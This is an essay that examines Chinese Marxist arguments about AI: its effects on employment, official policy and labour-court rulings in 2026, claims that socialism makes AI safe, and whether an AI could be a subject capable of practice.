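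The official urban unemployment rates for 2026 come from Teng Han's report on the August figures (2026) and TMTPost's report on the October figures (2026). The rates by age group exclude students.

| Age group | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| 16–24 | 18.9% | 17.2% |
| 25–29 | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| 30–59 | 3.9% | 3.9% |

Nearly one in five young people looking for work in August could not find any, but this doesn't show that AI was responsible. The rate had also been 18.9% in August 2025, and the statistics bureau's spokesman, Fu Linghui, blamed the summer rise on new graduates entering the market. He added that employment in software and information technology had clearly increased, even though these jobs are among the most exposed to AI. Firms could still be hiring fewer beginners because of AI, which the overall youth unemployment rate can't rule out.

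The figures may also miss part of the reserve army. Zhang Xiaochong, in the *Beijing News* article *Unemployment Falls to 5.1% in October* (2026), takes the 4.8% unemployment rate among rural migrants as a sign that they are doing well. But a migrant who loses a factory job and goes back to the village is no longer counted in the urban statistics. Marx included country people available for industry in the reserve army, as its "latent" part.

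Zhang Xiaochong also reports that high-tech industry creates fewer jobs than property or services for the same growth in output, and pays out less of its income as wages. This is awkward for a government that is relying on new quality productive forces for growth. An economy could raise total factor productivity, the Party's own measure of success, and still need fewer workers.

The figures for working hours fit Marx better. *Employment Broadly Stable in October* (Guo Jun, 2026) gives the official average for employees of enterprises as 48.3 hours a week. China's standard week has been 40 hours since 1995, and the law normally limits overtime to 36 hours a month, or about 8.3 hours a week, for a total of about 48.3. So the average employee works as long as the law normally allows, and many presumably work longer.

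If we spread those hours over the unemployed 5.1% as well, everybody would work just under 46 hours a week. This calculation is rough, because a graduate in accounting can't take over two hours of a welder's week, and most economists would object that the amount of work in an economy isn't fixed. But long hours and unemployment exist side by side in China, as we would expect from Marx's loop, and did so before AI could have had much effect.

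### What the government has done

In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a document on AI and employment (Li, 2026, *New policies seek to boost employment*). Several broader plans came first. In June the State Council issued a five-year employment plan, which *China to streamline its employment structure* (Zou, 2026) describes as seeking fuller employment and a fairer job market. In July the labour ministry published its own plan, which included programmes to create AI jobs and help workers change occupation (*Science and Technology Daily*, 2026). That month four government bodies also called for a system to assess AI's impact on employment (Jiemian News, 2026).

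The promised document, dated 16 October, lists eighteen measures (State Council General Office, 2026). The government published it a week later. Under these measures, officials should favour AI where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and be cautious about its scope and pace in industries that employ many people. If a project needing market-access approval could cause heavy job losses, reviewers must also assess the employment risk. Firms introducing AI on a large scale should consider a "buffer period" in which they warn affected workers and help them find other posts.

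The call for caution is the most surprising part, because the "AI Plus" programme sets targets for rapid uptake. The two policies can coexist if firms adopt AI mainly where they can't find staff. Otherwise, local officials will have to choose between caution and the uptake targets, which are easier to measure.

Most of the measures that would cost employers money are voluntary. The General Office only "encourages" firms to explore the buffer period. It promises training, job referrals and unemployment benefit paid on time, and wants more flexible workers to join the pension scheme. Its most definite proposals on distribution are better pay systems for AI staff and top experts, and minimum-wage guidance for skilled workers. These would mainly help the people AI makes more valuable. The document includes neither a shorter working week nor a basic income.

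### "AI replaced the post" in court

Chinese courts have been more specific than the theorists or the ministries. Under Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law, an employer may dismiss a worker if "objective circumstances" have changed so much that the contract can't continue, and the two sides have tried and failed to agree on new terms. The employer then owes severance pay, normally one month's wages for each year of service. An employer who dismisses a worker unlawfully owes twice that amount.

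*Workers' Daily* (2026) described a case from Guangzhou in June. A company abolished its graphic design posts, saying that AI could do the work, and dismissed a designer called Wei, who had worked there for more than three years. It paid Wei about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 in place of a month's notice. The courts ordered it to pay another 35,000. Chen Shiyuan, the judge who handled the appeal, said that a change counts as objective only if it is outside the company's control. AI might meet this test in some trades, but this company had chosen to reorganise and still needed designers.

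The Yantai news site Shuimu (2026) reported in November that a company had dismissed Kang, a cashier it had employed since 2015, because of its new intelligent finance system. The Yantai Intermediate Court found that the company's documents proved only that managers had made a decision, not that the technology had made it necessary. The company had also rated Kang unfit for its other vacancies before any consultation. It had to pay another 78,000 yuan.

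Other workers have won similar rulings. *China Youth Daily* (2026) reported that a worker in Hangzhou won about 260,000 yuan after a dispute of more than a year. In July, China.com.cn (2026) reported another award of double compensation.

The judges have in effect applied Marx's distinction between a machine and its use. The employers argued that technology had abolished the job, and the courts ruled that management had abolished it. These rulings use the distinction better than most of the theoretical papers do, because they hold the employer responsible and make it pay. They don't depend on socialism, though, since courts in many capitalist countries also require employers to justify redundancies.

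The rulings don't ban AI-related dismissals. A company is much more likely to win if it negotiates properly and offers retraining and a reasonable alternative post. Wei's award of about four months' pay makes displacement more expensive for employers but doesn't provide a lasting income. We also can't tell from a few publicised cases how many workers never sue. The rulings don't help young people who were never hired.

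### Does displacement become free time under socialism?

Labour saved by AI becomes free time only if someone uses the gains to pay displaced workers an income and shortens the working week for those who still have jobs. China has some of the institutions this requires, but they do not currently turn displacement into free time.

| Remedy | Proposal | What China had in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter hours | Yang: the Party orders all firms to cut hours, by an unstated amount | A 40-hour standard and a 48.3-hour average |
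| Retraining | General Office: training, advance warning, help with changing jobs | Training programmes, but advance warning only encouraged |
| New distribution | Yang: basic income from state profits, "citizen technical shares" | Neither |
| Public ownership | Liu Haijun: collective ownership, perhaps using a blockchain | A large state sector, but most urban jobs in private firms |

Yang says state-owned firms can fund the basic income with only a limited rise in taxes, but gives no amount. According to the finance ministry, the budget that collects the state's returns from its firms took in about 680 billion yuan in 2024. Shared among 1.4 billion people, that is about 480 yuan each, or 40 yuan a month. Even if the state handed out the entire pre-tax profit of its non-financial firms, about 4.35 trillion yuan, each person would get roughly 3,100 yuan a year, less than 6% of the average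 urban income. AI could increase these profits, but many of China's leading AI developers are private, so the state would have to tax or buy them to use their profits.

Yang is also inconsistent about how a basic income would affect people. Yang says it makes them idle under capitalism but frees them to create under socialism, because there they share in the returns on public capital. Yet Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a publicly owned oil fund since 1982. Such a scheme can exist in a capitalist country, though it needs public assets and a government willing to share the proceeds.

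China already has unemployment insurance, but people must normally have contributed for a year to claim it, and payments stop after two years at most. It can support a dismissed cashier between jobs, but new graduates who have never had a job get nothing, although young people have by far the highest unemployment rate.

Yang is probably right that the Party has the power to shorten working hours. In 2021 it all but abolished the private tutoring industry within months. In the same year the Supreme People's Court declared the "996" schedule (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week) unlawful. But the average week is still 48.3 hours, so the Party seems to lack the will to enforce the existing limit. One likely reason is competition. Yang says that capitalist countries can't fund a basic income because higher taxes would make their firms less competitive, but shorter hours would create the same problem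 for Chinese exporters, which sell in the same markets. Capitalist countries have still shortened the week, from 80 hours to 40 by Yang's account, and France later legislated for 35.

Yang attributes those earlier cuts to the continuous struggle of the working class, not to the kindness of employers. China's only legal trade union federation is under Party leadership, and workers can't set up independent unions. Yang argues that this makes unions stronger, and reports that the federation has helped set up wage talks at twelve large platform companies, covering 17.8 million workers. That is an achievement if the talks raise pay, but Yang doesn't say whether they have. In the Yantai case, the company's own union objected in writing to Kang's dismissal, but the company went ahead, and the objection helped only later, as evidence in court.

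## Does socialism ensure that AI serves the people?

Yang's plan for displaced workers depends on a socialist state using its power over AI for their benefit. Most Chinese authors assume the state will do this, but Yuan Wei (2021) argues for it in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* Yuan, who teaches in the school of Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, first argues that AI can't take over by itself because it is incapable of practice. The second half of the paper is about what people will do with AI.

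### Yuan's argument

Yuan complains that optimists point to better medical diagnoses and pessimists to lost jobs, and that neither side looks for the cause behind these cases. Yuan finds it in the mode of production:

1. The benefits and risks of AI come from how people use it, not from AI itself.
2. How people use it depends on who owns it and on the society's prevailing values.
3. The mode of production determines both the ownership and the values.
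4. Capitalist production aims at profit, while socialist production aims at the benefit of the whole society.
5. So the great risks of AI come from its capitalist use, and socialism removes them.
6. The risks that remain under socialism are small and controllable, and do not threaten human survival.

The great risks Yuan lists are mass unemployment, a rich minority that uses AI and genetic engineering to become a superior caste, the sale of private data, and war fought with intelligent weapons. Yuan concludes that China, as a socialist country, has already resolved the major risks at the root and should seize the chance to develop AI. A *Qiushi* commentary similarly links loss of control over AI to market-led governance in the United States.

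Much of this is plausible. The same scheduling software can give nurses the shifts they ask for or keep them on call all week, and which it does often depends on who bought it and why. But Yuan also says that several factors affect the outcome and that the mode of production is only the most fundamental. If so, changing it should reduce the risks, but the other factors could still cause serious harm. Step 6 has hardly any support either. Yuan's only example of a remaining risk is that people who fall out might use AI to attack each other.

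### Accidents under any owner

The word "use" has two meanings in this argument. In step 1 it can mean running a system at all, which makes the step true, since a reactor that nobody switches on never explodes. In step 2 it means the purpose for which people run the system, which ownership does influence. But a system can do harm even when its owner runs it for a good purpose, and the argument doesn't connect this kind of harm to ownership.

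The Chernobyl nuclear power station in the Soviet Union was dangerous for physical reasons that had nothing to do with who owned it. It belonged to the state, supplied the public with electricity and had no shareholders. On 26 April 1986, its operators were running a safety test on a reactor with two dangerous features. The chain reaction sped up when the cooling water boiled, and the control rods had graphite sections that briefly increased the power in part of the reactor as the rods went in. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

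A Marxist could reply that the social system still mattered, and it did. Soviet engineers had noticed the problem with the rods at another plant in 1983 but had not fixed it at Chernobyl. The day before the explosion, the grid controller in Kyiv delayed the test for hours to keep electricity flowing, which left it to a night shift that had not prepared for it. But these failings occurred in a planned economy with public ownership. Capitalist firms have their own failings. In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant's managers had shut down a refrigeration unit that might have slowed the leak, partly to save money. China has also had disasters under public ownership. In August 1975, the Banqiao dam and dozens of others in Henan province failed in a typhoon, killing about 26,000 people by the official count.

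The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people manage them. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody can foresee, and too fast for anyone to step in. Other researchers think Perrow was too pessimistic, because some organisations run such systems for decades without a disaster. But Perrow's two conditions do not depend on who owns the system, and AI could easily meet both.

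Yuan considers only two dangers, a machine that rebels and an owner who exploits people, and overlooks machines that simply go wrong. For example, a state hospital might train a model to find tumours on chest scans, then buy scanners from a different maker, and the model might start to miss tumours even though nobody was trying to make a profit. Ownership may affect whether the hospital has a reason to hide the mistake, but it doesn't affect how the model processes the new scans.

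Zhou Li's *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026) starts from the same theory and is more careful. Zhou says that a country's social system, economy and AI governance influence how people use AI, who gains and where the risks lie. But Zhou also attributes some risks to AI's "inherent" fragility, and warns that AI could escape control if the data are faulty or governance fails.

### Harm in the design

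Some Marxists object to step 1 for a different reason. They argue that capitalism affects the machine before anyone uses it. Yan, in *Technology in General and Historical Modes*, criticises the Hungarian philosopher György Márkus for separating technology from social relations when he interprets Marx. Yan says that anyone who separates them has to conclude that only capitalism's social relations are at fault, not its technology, and that socialism can therefore simply inherit the machines. Yuan's conclusion is very close to this, though Yan doesn't discuss Yuan.

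Yan points out that Marx thought capital transforms the work process itself. One of Marx's examples is how capitalist production removes the "pores" of the working day, the short gaps when a craftsman changes tools or moves to another bench. A dispatch program that never leaves a courier idle removes such gaps too. As in the China Post example, a change of owner alone wouldn't bring them back.

In Links' *AI, Marxism & productive forces*, the socialist writer Michael Pröbsting criticises Marxists who treat technology as neutral, with Stalin as his main example, and describes AI as a productive force that is turning into a destructive one. Pröbsting is right that owners influence what gets invented. But he lists nuclear power plants among capitalism's destructive forces, although the first one to supply a public grid opened in the Soviet Union, at Obninsk in 1954. If a technology is dangerous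 because of the interests that shaped it, those interests need not be capitalist.

### Who owns China's leading AI firms?

Yuan's step 2 gives ownership a central role, and private founders and investors own much of Chinese AI. DeepSeek, for example, took its first outside money in June 2026. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the company raised about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in around 20 billion of his own money.

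State investors put in much more in October, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi summarised its figures:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | About 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Tencent | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Battery maker CATL and its chairman | 5 billion | 10 billion |
| National AI fund | 1 billion | 1 billion |
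| All state investors, share of the total | 2% | 27% |

These percentages are shares of the money raised, not of the company. In the first round, the state's 1 billion yuan bought about 0.25% of DeepSeek. In the second, state investors put in roughly 28 billion, which would have bought less than 6% even if the company's valuation had not risen since June. According to Zhidongxi, every outside investor in the first round except the national AI fund had to give up its votes and invest through an entity that Liang holds.

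Step 2 therefore implies that DeepSeek's AI will serve private profit. But Jiang reports that Liang told investors DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. This goal is different from both making a profit and meeting the people's needs, and many AI researchers in California share it. If people in two different economic systems hold the same values, those values can't depend on the mode of production as simply as step 3 requires.

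Engels would probably have objected to step 3 too. In an 1890 letter that Pröbsting quotes, he wrote that the economy determines history only "in the last instance", and that politics, law and even philosophical theories often decide the form events take. If the economy's influence is limited in this way, it can't guarantee what a particular company will do with a particular AI model.

DeepSeek's ownership may also make Chinese technology look more private than it is. Wency Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. This money comes through national funds, local governments' investment vehicles, state-owned firms and privately managed funds, which don't all have the same goals.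 A city's fund, for example, may invest mainly to get a factory built in the city.

### Control without ownership

The government also controls firms in which it owns very little, because a 1% stake with a veto can give it more control than a much larger stake without votes. In January 2023, a fund under China's internet regulator bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. People familiar with the deal said the aim was to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video site and web browser, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). The subsidiary also appointed a director with the same name as an official at the regulator. In Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, the law scholar Angela Zhang says that similar stakes in Sina and ByteDance allowed the government to appoint a director and veto important decisions.

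Party committees are more widespread. About a fifth of private businesses had a Party organisation in 2010, and nearly three quarters did by 2017. Their influence varies a good deal. At the internet company NetEase, the Party secretary is a vice president, but the company says the committee has no influence on commercial decisions. The committee did guide a team that checked news content during Party congresses. According to The Nation's *What's Left of Communism in China?*, newer guidelines call for private companies to accept the Party's power to decide on personnel, though it was too early to say what this would mean in practice.

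The best evidence that these committees help workers comes from *CCP committees, worker benefits and firm performance*. The study relies on a Party rule that a workplace with more than three full members should set up a Party organisation. Firms just above and just below this threshold should otherwise be similar, so any sudden difference between them is probably due to the committee. The study found that committees improved workers' pensions, unemployment insurance and workplace safety. Yuan could have cited a result like this. But the study also describes the committees as important when the formal institutions that protect workers are weak, which reflects poorly on the system as a whole.

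The state has even more influence over the resources AI firms need. Haiqing Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, quotes the official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The government plans power stations together with data centres, and has moved computing to western provinces where land and electricity are cheap. It also guarantees demand for Chinese chips, partly by guiding state-linked data centres away from Nvidia. This gives officials a lot of control over how much computing power China has and whose chips it uses, but much less over whether a particular chatbot is good for its users.

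### What does a socialist owner want?

According to step 4, socialist production aims at social benefit. But a manager can't act on "social benefit" until somebody turns it into a target. Soviet planners often set targets by weight, and Khrushchev complained that factories made chandeliers needlessly heavy as a result. China's 70% uptake target for AI devices and agents carries a similar risk.

A state also has interests of its own. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that in September China's minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. Any government would worry about that, but what keeps a government secure doesn't always serve the people it governs. Yuan blames the loss of privacy on capitalism's tendency to turn everything into a commodity, but a police camera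 network can record where everybody goes without selling anything.

### Rivalry between states

Yuan concedes that the threat of war can't disappear as long as capitalism exists anywhere. China therefore remains exposed to war, the worst risk on Yuan's list, whatever its own system. This contradicts the conclusion that China has already resolved the major risks.

The concession may also be too small, because it depends on the assumption that wars come from capitalism. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and China invaded Vietnam in 1979, though all three governments called themselves socialist.

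Rivalry can push states to develop AI quickly, much as competition pushed each workshop to automate in the earlier example. Two governments could both prefer to develop AI slowly, but each would hurry for fear that the other might get ahead. Zhou Li writes that whoever gains the initiative in AI will gain the initiative in future international competition. The Chinese government's position in September fits this pattern. The government warned about AI's risks but, as Rao reports, rejected American calls to slow down.

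The comparison isn't exact. A firm that falls behind may go bankrupt within a few years, while a large country with nuclear weapons can fall behind and survive. Governments can also sign treaties to limit what they build, so they have more choice than firms do. But they don't always comply. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

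Some Marxists have cited this kind of rivalry as evidence that the Soviet Union was not socialist. The British Trotskyist Tony Cliff argued that military competition with the West forced the Soviet state to invest at the expense of its workers, just as market competition forces a firm to do. He therefore called the system "state capitalism".

### Is China socialist enough for the argument?

Several foreign Marxists say much the same about China. In *China and Socialism* (2005), the American economists Martin Hart-Landsberg and Paul Burkett argued that each market reform created problems that the leadership solved with further market reforms, until the country was capitalist. The same year, the geographer David Harvey wrote of neoliberalism "with Chinese characteristics". Michael Roberts, a British Marxist economist, disagrees that China is capitalist, because the state still controls the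 banks and the most important industries. But he doesn't call it socialist either, since its workers do not run the state.

Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2023), who write outside the Marxist tradition, use the term "party-state capitalism" in *The State and Capitalism in China* for an economy in which the state is a powerful owner and regulator and expects markets to serve its goals.

If any of these critics is right, Yuan's argument could be sound and still not apply to China. But if Marxists say that every country where AI does serious harm was never really socialist, then no country could count as evidence against the claim that socialism makes AI safe, and we couldn't learn anything about an actual country from that claim.

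The official answer is that China is in the primary stage of socialism. The Party adopted this doctrine in 1987 and expects the stage to last at least a century from the 1950s. On this view, a country that is still developing its productive forces needs private firms, so DeepSeek's private ownership is compatible with socialism. But step 4 describes an economy in which the means of production no longer belong to a few people. The Party uses the primary stage to explain why China doesn't yet have such an economy, so Yuan can't rely on this description.

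Another answer is that the state guides capital. Lan praises China for "harnessing" capital, which means encouraging investment while preventing capital's "disorderly expansion". The government has shown that it can stop private owners. It blocked the stock-market listing of the financial company Ant Group in 2020 and barred the ride-hailing company DiDi from taking new customers in 2021. Making a company serve the public is harder, because officials have to know what is going wrong and want to fix it, even when that would slow the growth they are also supposed to deliver.

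Chinese authors also point to the state's ability to mobilise the whole country. Lan quotes Xi's call to use the "new-type whole-nation system" for AI, and the building programme Yu describes makes the state's ability to do so credible. But mobilisation also magnifies mistakes. During the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, the government had millions of people making steel in backyard furnaces. Much of the steel was useless, and the campaign contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions. The Party later called the Great Leap a serious error.

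### Possible, likely or certain

Chinese authors often conflate the claim that socialism makes it possible for AI to serve the people with the stronger claims that it makes this likely or certain. In a single paper, Lan first says that socialism gives technology the "practical possibility" of serving human development, and that the freedom AI could bring is not automatic. Lan later calls China's system a "fundamental guarantee" that AI will always serve the people's interests.

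A socialist government that owns the power stations and can overrule any company has the means to direct AI towards public needs. But capitalist countries can also tax AI companies and run public hospitals, so this doesn't give socialism much of an advantage.

Whether socialism makes good use of AI likely is an empirical question, and Marxists have some supporting evidence besides the study of Party committees. In the mid-2000s, several times as many miners died per tonne of coal in China's small township mines as in its large state mines. The state mines were also larger and better equipped, so we can't attribute the whole difference to ownership. For AI, researchers would need to compare similar systems under public and private owners, for instance by measuring how often they make serious errors and how quickly someone corrects them.

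Yuan needs the claim of certainty to say that China has already resolved the major risks, but it is the weakest of the three claims. It requires every step of the argument to hold without exception, and accidents and wars between socialist states are exceptions. Chinese policy doesn't rely on the claim either. The State Council's eighteen measures on AI and jobs would be pointless if the system already guaranteed a good outcome.

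Some Chinese authors therefore treat AI that serves the people as something still to be achieved. Even Lan, who writes of a guarantee, wants laws on AI, ethical standards and public participation in governing it, so that it does not become a tool of a minority. Zhou Li writes that investors take most of the extra profit from AI and that workers have trouble getting a share. Zhou discusses two remedies proposed by foreign scholars: a state fund that puts income from the AI industry back into domestic computing and training, and a basic wage that doesn't depend on having a particular job.

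## Can a machine be a subject if practice makes the human?

Before claiming that socialism makes AI safe, Yuan claims in the same paper that AI could never rule people by itself. According to Yuan, people who fear this assume without noticing that AI is a kind of human being with superior abilities. Yuan thinks practice is what makes humans human, so if AI is incapable of practice, the fear has no basis.

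### Why Yuan thinks AI cannot practise

Yuan identifies five marks of practice and finds all of them missing in AI. The first three are purpose, creativity and self-awareness. A carpenter making a table has it in mind before cutting any wood, can design one unlike any other, and knows that she is making a table. The other two marks concern the exchange between the carpenter and the wood. She shapes the wood to meet a need, so some of her skill and taste end up in the table. She also changes through working with the wood, because she learns how oak splits and will work differently next time.

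| Mark of practice | Yuan's claim about AI | Behaviour that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It only carries out instructions, even when it "learns" | Choosing steps towards a goal and changing them when they fail |
| Creativity | It cannot go beyond its algorithm or invent anything | Finding something that no person had found |
| Self-awareness | It does not know what it is doing | Describing its own activity correctly, though Yuan would not accept this |
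| Needs | It has none, not even an animal's | Acting to keep itself in existence |
| Being changed by what it works on | It does not really learn, and each new setting needs a new algorithm | Getting better at unfamiliar tasks through experience |

Yuan concludes that AI is the objectification of human powers, or "machine 2.0". Earlier machines replaced physical labour, and AI also replaces some mental labour.

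Yuan submitted the paper in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Later systems are still a fair test of its argument, because Yuan says that no AI can practise, including future AI.

### The five marks in 2026

The claim about purpose is already hard to defend in its testable form. People now give AI agents a goal, and the agents divide it into steps, try them, and change the plan when a step fails. A coding agent told to fix a bug, for example, may run the program, detect that its first repair breaks something else, and try another. The person who asked for the repair did not choose those steps and may not know what they were.

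Yuan could reply that the goal came from a person, which is true, but an architect's brief also comes from a client, and we don't conclude that architects have no purposes. Yuan could add that the agents' whole tendency to pursue goals comes from their training. A Marxist should be careful with this reply because, under historical materialism, people's purposes also come from the society that formed them, so the same reasoning would imply that a cotton spinner has no real purposes.

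Yuan writes that AI cannot invent anything new, but the program AlphaGo had already made a small invention in 2016, when it played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that commentators at first suspected a mistake. Nobody had taught the program this move, and AlphaGo calculated about a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play it. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and professionals later studied it.

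Yuan also words the claim another way, saying that AI cannot go beyond the range of its algorithm. Neither this example nor any other could disprove that, because a program can only produce what its algorithm allows. Human thought is limited by the brain in the same sense.

The philosopher Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences sets a harder test, though evidence could still show whether AI meets it. In the *Guangming Daily* interview *Can AI Really Surpass Humans?*, Zhao (2026) calls rearranging existing material "work" and reserves "creation" for introducing new problems, concepts and kinds of experience. Zhao grants that AI has solved mathematical problems that had long defeated people, but says that it does not yet create. Zhao adds that most human thinking is also mere work, so people have no grounds for mocking AI. If mathematicians began to organise their research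 around a concept that a model had introduced, AI would meet at least part of Zhao's test.

Yuan's argument about self-awareness relies on the American philosopher John Searle, who imagined sitting in a locked room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese characters to other Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, he follows the rules and passes back answers, and they take him for a native speaker although he doesn't understand any Chinese. In Yuan's view, AlphaGo likewise beat Lee without knowing that it was playing Go.

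A current chatbot can say that it is playing Go, explain a move and admit a blunder. But Searle designed his Chinese room argument for this kind of case, so better answers can't refute it. He argued that manipulating symbols by their shape is not enough for meaning, which is a substantive claim and not just a definition. Philosophers have disputed it since 1980, for example by replying that the whole room understands Chinese even if the man inside does not. It is an odd argument for a Marxist to rely on, though, because Searle thought that the biology of the brain produces understanding, and labour plays no part in his argument.

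Searle's Chinese room is assumed to give good answers, so an AI like the room can answer as well as anybody while understanding nothing. Jiang Yi (2019), in *Conceptual Analysis of the Distinction between Artificial Intelligence and Self-Consciousness*, argues that the Chinese debate should separate intelligence from consciousness before asking what AI has. Yuan conflates the two, and so treats an argument about what AI experiences as if it limited what AI can do.

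Yuan's strongest argument is about needs. Marx and Engels began their account of history with people who have to eat, drink and find shelter before they can do anything else, and no AI system is in that position. A data centre needs electricity, but the model running there does not work to obtain it. An AI agent usually does nothing without instructions, while a person left alone still gets hungry and bored. This difference is real, but a system can pursue a goal without having needs, as a chess program does when it plays to win.

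The claim that AI is not changed by what it works on was already doubtful when Yuan made it. AlphaGo improved partly by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started in 2017 with only the rules. After three days of practising against itself, it beat the version that had defeated Lee, winning 100 games to nil. A later version used one algorithm to learn Go, chess and shogi, training separately for each, so even then a new setting did not need a new algorithm.

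Developers now train language models on a similar principle. The model attempts a proof or a piece of code, a checker marks it right or wrong, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that successful approaches become more likely. After many rounds, the model can solve problems it has never seen. Yuan says this kind of learning is not "real", but doesn't say what a machine would have to do for its learning to be real.

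A better objection is that most models stop changing once their developer releases them. The carpenter learns while she works, but a released model's parameters stay the same however many tables it designs, although it may keep notes. This difference comes from how companies run their systems, and engineers may remove it.

### Acting and answering for it

*Can an AI Agent be a Moral Subject* (2026) starts from the same theory of practice and argues that AI cannot be responsible for what it does. In its view, algorithms and data determine everything an AI system does, so the system lacks the freedom that people gain in practice. The system is also outside the social relations of production, so it cannot have moral feelings or responsibilities, which people acquired over a long history of working together.

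Determinism is a poor argument for a Marxist to use against the idea that a machine can be a subject. Engels followed Hegel in holding that freedom is insight into necessity. On this view, people are free when they understand the laws that govern them and can put those laws to use, so a being can be free even if causes determine its behaviour.

The second reason would also apply to slaves. Marx recalls in *Capital* that the ancients classed the slave as a speaking tool, the ox as a half-speaking one and the plough as a silent one. Slaves took part in production as somebody's instruments, yet they could plan, refuse and rebel. So we can't judge whether a being is a subject from its official place in the relations of production. The paper could answer that slaves were human beings whom a human society had formed, and that software is not. That is true, but it makes membership of human society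 the criterion, and no machine could meet that criterion through its behaviour.

The paper's practical warning is stronger than its metaphysics. It warns that treating AI as a moral subject would create a new kind of alienation, because people would hand over their moral judgement and the powerful could use AI to avoid responsibility. The Guangzhou company tried something similar when it blamed AI for its designer's dismissal, and the court did not accept it. But this is a reason to keep humans accountable whatever AI turns out to be. It doesn't show that AI can't think, since small children can think and we don't hold them responsible for damage either.

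Li, Bai and Xiong (2025), in *Ontology Analysis on the Subject Qualification of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, are more open about what drives the conclusion. They complain that other scholars only weigh functions and technical realities. Their own denial that generative AI can be a subject rests on what they call the "bottom line" of humanism. People can have good reasons to draw such a line, as they do when they refuse to put a price on a human life. Drawing it commits them to a way of treating AI, but it doesn't help with forecasting.

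### "Materialised labour", from a computer scientist

The view of AI as stored labour also appears outside schools of Marxism. Yang Jianlei (2026), a professor of computer science at Beihang University in Beijing, wrote one of three essays that *Red Flag Manuscripts* published in June under the title *The Stronger AI Becomes, What Do We Need More?* Yang rejects the idea that AI resembles a subject. He describes a large model as a statistical modelling system, with the algorithm as its engine, computing power as its foundation and data as its raw material. The model compresses huge amounts of data, extracts regularities and uses them to predict new cases. Yang says AI remains "materialised labour" and an extension of human intellect however large the computing clusters become, with no consciousness, value judgement or moral responsibility of its own.

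The technical description is reasonable, but it doesn't support the conclusion, because describing how something works doesn't settle what it can do. One could describe a brain as cells that exchange chemicals and electrical signals and leave out everything that interests us about people. Yang Jianlei also says that the same systems recognize patterns far better than humans do and show the first signs of scientific discovery.

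The essay then says that industrial machines have evolved from tools that passively execute into "active collaborative agents" that perceive and decide. A few paragraphs later, it again calls AI a new type of production tool. These descriptions can both be true if "tool" refers to what AI is for and "agent" to how it behaves. But the essay uses "tool" to calm fears that machines will replace people, and those fears are about how machines behave.

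The phrase "extension of human intellect" is similarly ambiguous. It fairly describes where a model's abilities came from, since people wrote the text and built the chips. But it also suggests that the abilities still work on our behalf, as a telescope does, which doesn't follow from their origin. Xiao Feng, who lets the line between stored and living labour move, could at least say that stored labour had begun to act.

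In the same issue, Wang Xiaowei starts from a less comfortable position and asks how people can defend their place as subjects when technology can take over so many of their abilities. People would have nothing to defend if, by definition, only humans could be subjects, so Wang Xiaowei evidently thinks of subjecthood as something people exercise by making judgements themselves, and can therefore lose.

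### Could organised matter think?

One might expect materialists to accept thinking machines easily, because they reject the idea of an immaterial soul, traditionally the best reason for saying that a machine could never think. If thought is what matter does when it is organised in a certain way, then whether silicon can be organised that way is a question for science.

Engels gives this reading some support. In *Dialectics of Nature* he wrote that if matter one day destroys the thinking mind on earth, it must produce one again somewhere else. So he didn't believe that thought belonged to one species on one planet. He also expected scientists to trace thought to molecular and chemical motions in the brain, though he doubted that this would fully explain its essence. But he was writing about minds that evolve, not minds that people build.

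Yuan quotes Engels's claim that labour created man himself, which comes from an 1876 essay on the transition from ape to human. Engels argued that walking upright freed the hands, that using tools developed them, and that working together gave our ancestors something to say to each other. Speech followed, and labour and speech together drove the growth of the brain. On this account, the brain that thought depends on is itself a product of social labour. But in the same essay Engels accepted that animals can act in a planned way, and he saw the beginnings of planning in all living matter. Yuan's first mark of practice would therefore not have been enough for Engels to distinguish humans from other animals.

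Chinese Marxists encountered the question in the 1950s and 1960s through cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. *Integrating Humans with Machines* (2024), a study of science fiction from the period, explains that Chinese writers mainly saw cybernetics as useful for automating production. The translators chose to call it the "theory of control" rather than the "theory of brain mechanisms".

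In 1963 Xiong Maosheng of Sun Yat-sen University, where Yuan now teaches, supervised a paper on the philosophical dispute over whether machines can think. The university journal later printed it as *The Ideological Struggle over "Can Machines Think?"* (1975), with an editors' note attacking the idea that they can as "reactionary". The paper reports that some foreign scholars held that thought is a social product and needs chemical processes that machines lack, while a Soviet scientist said that people cannot think without a brain but might create a brain that thinks without people.

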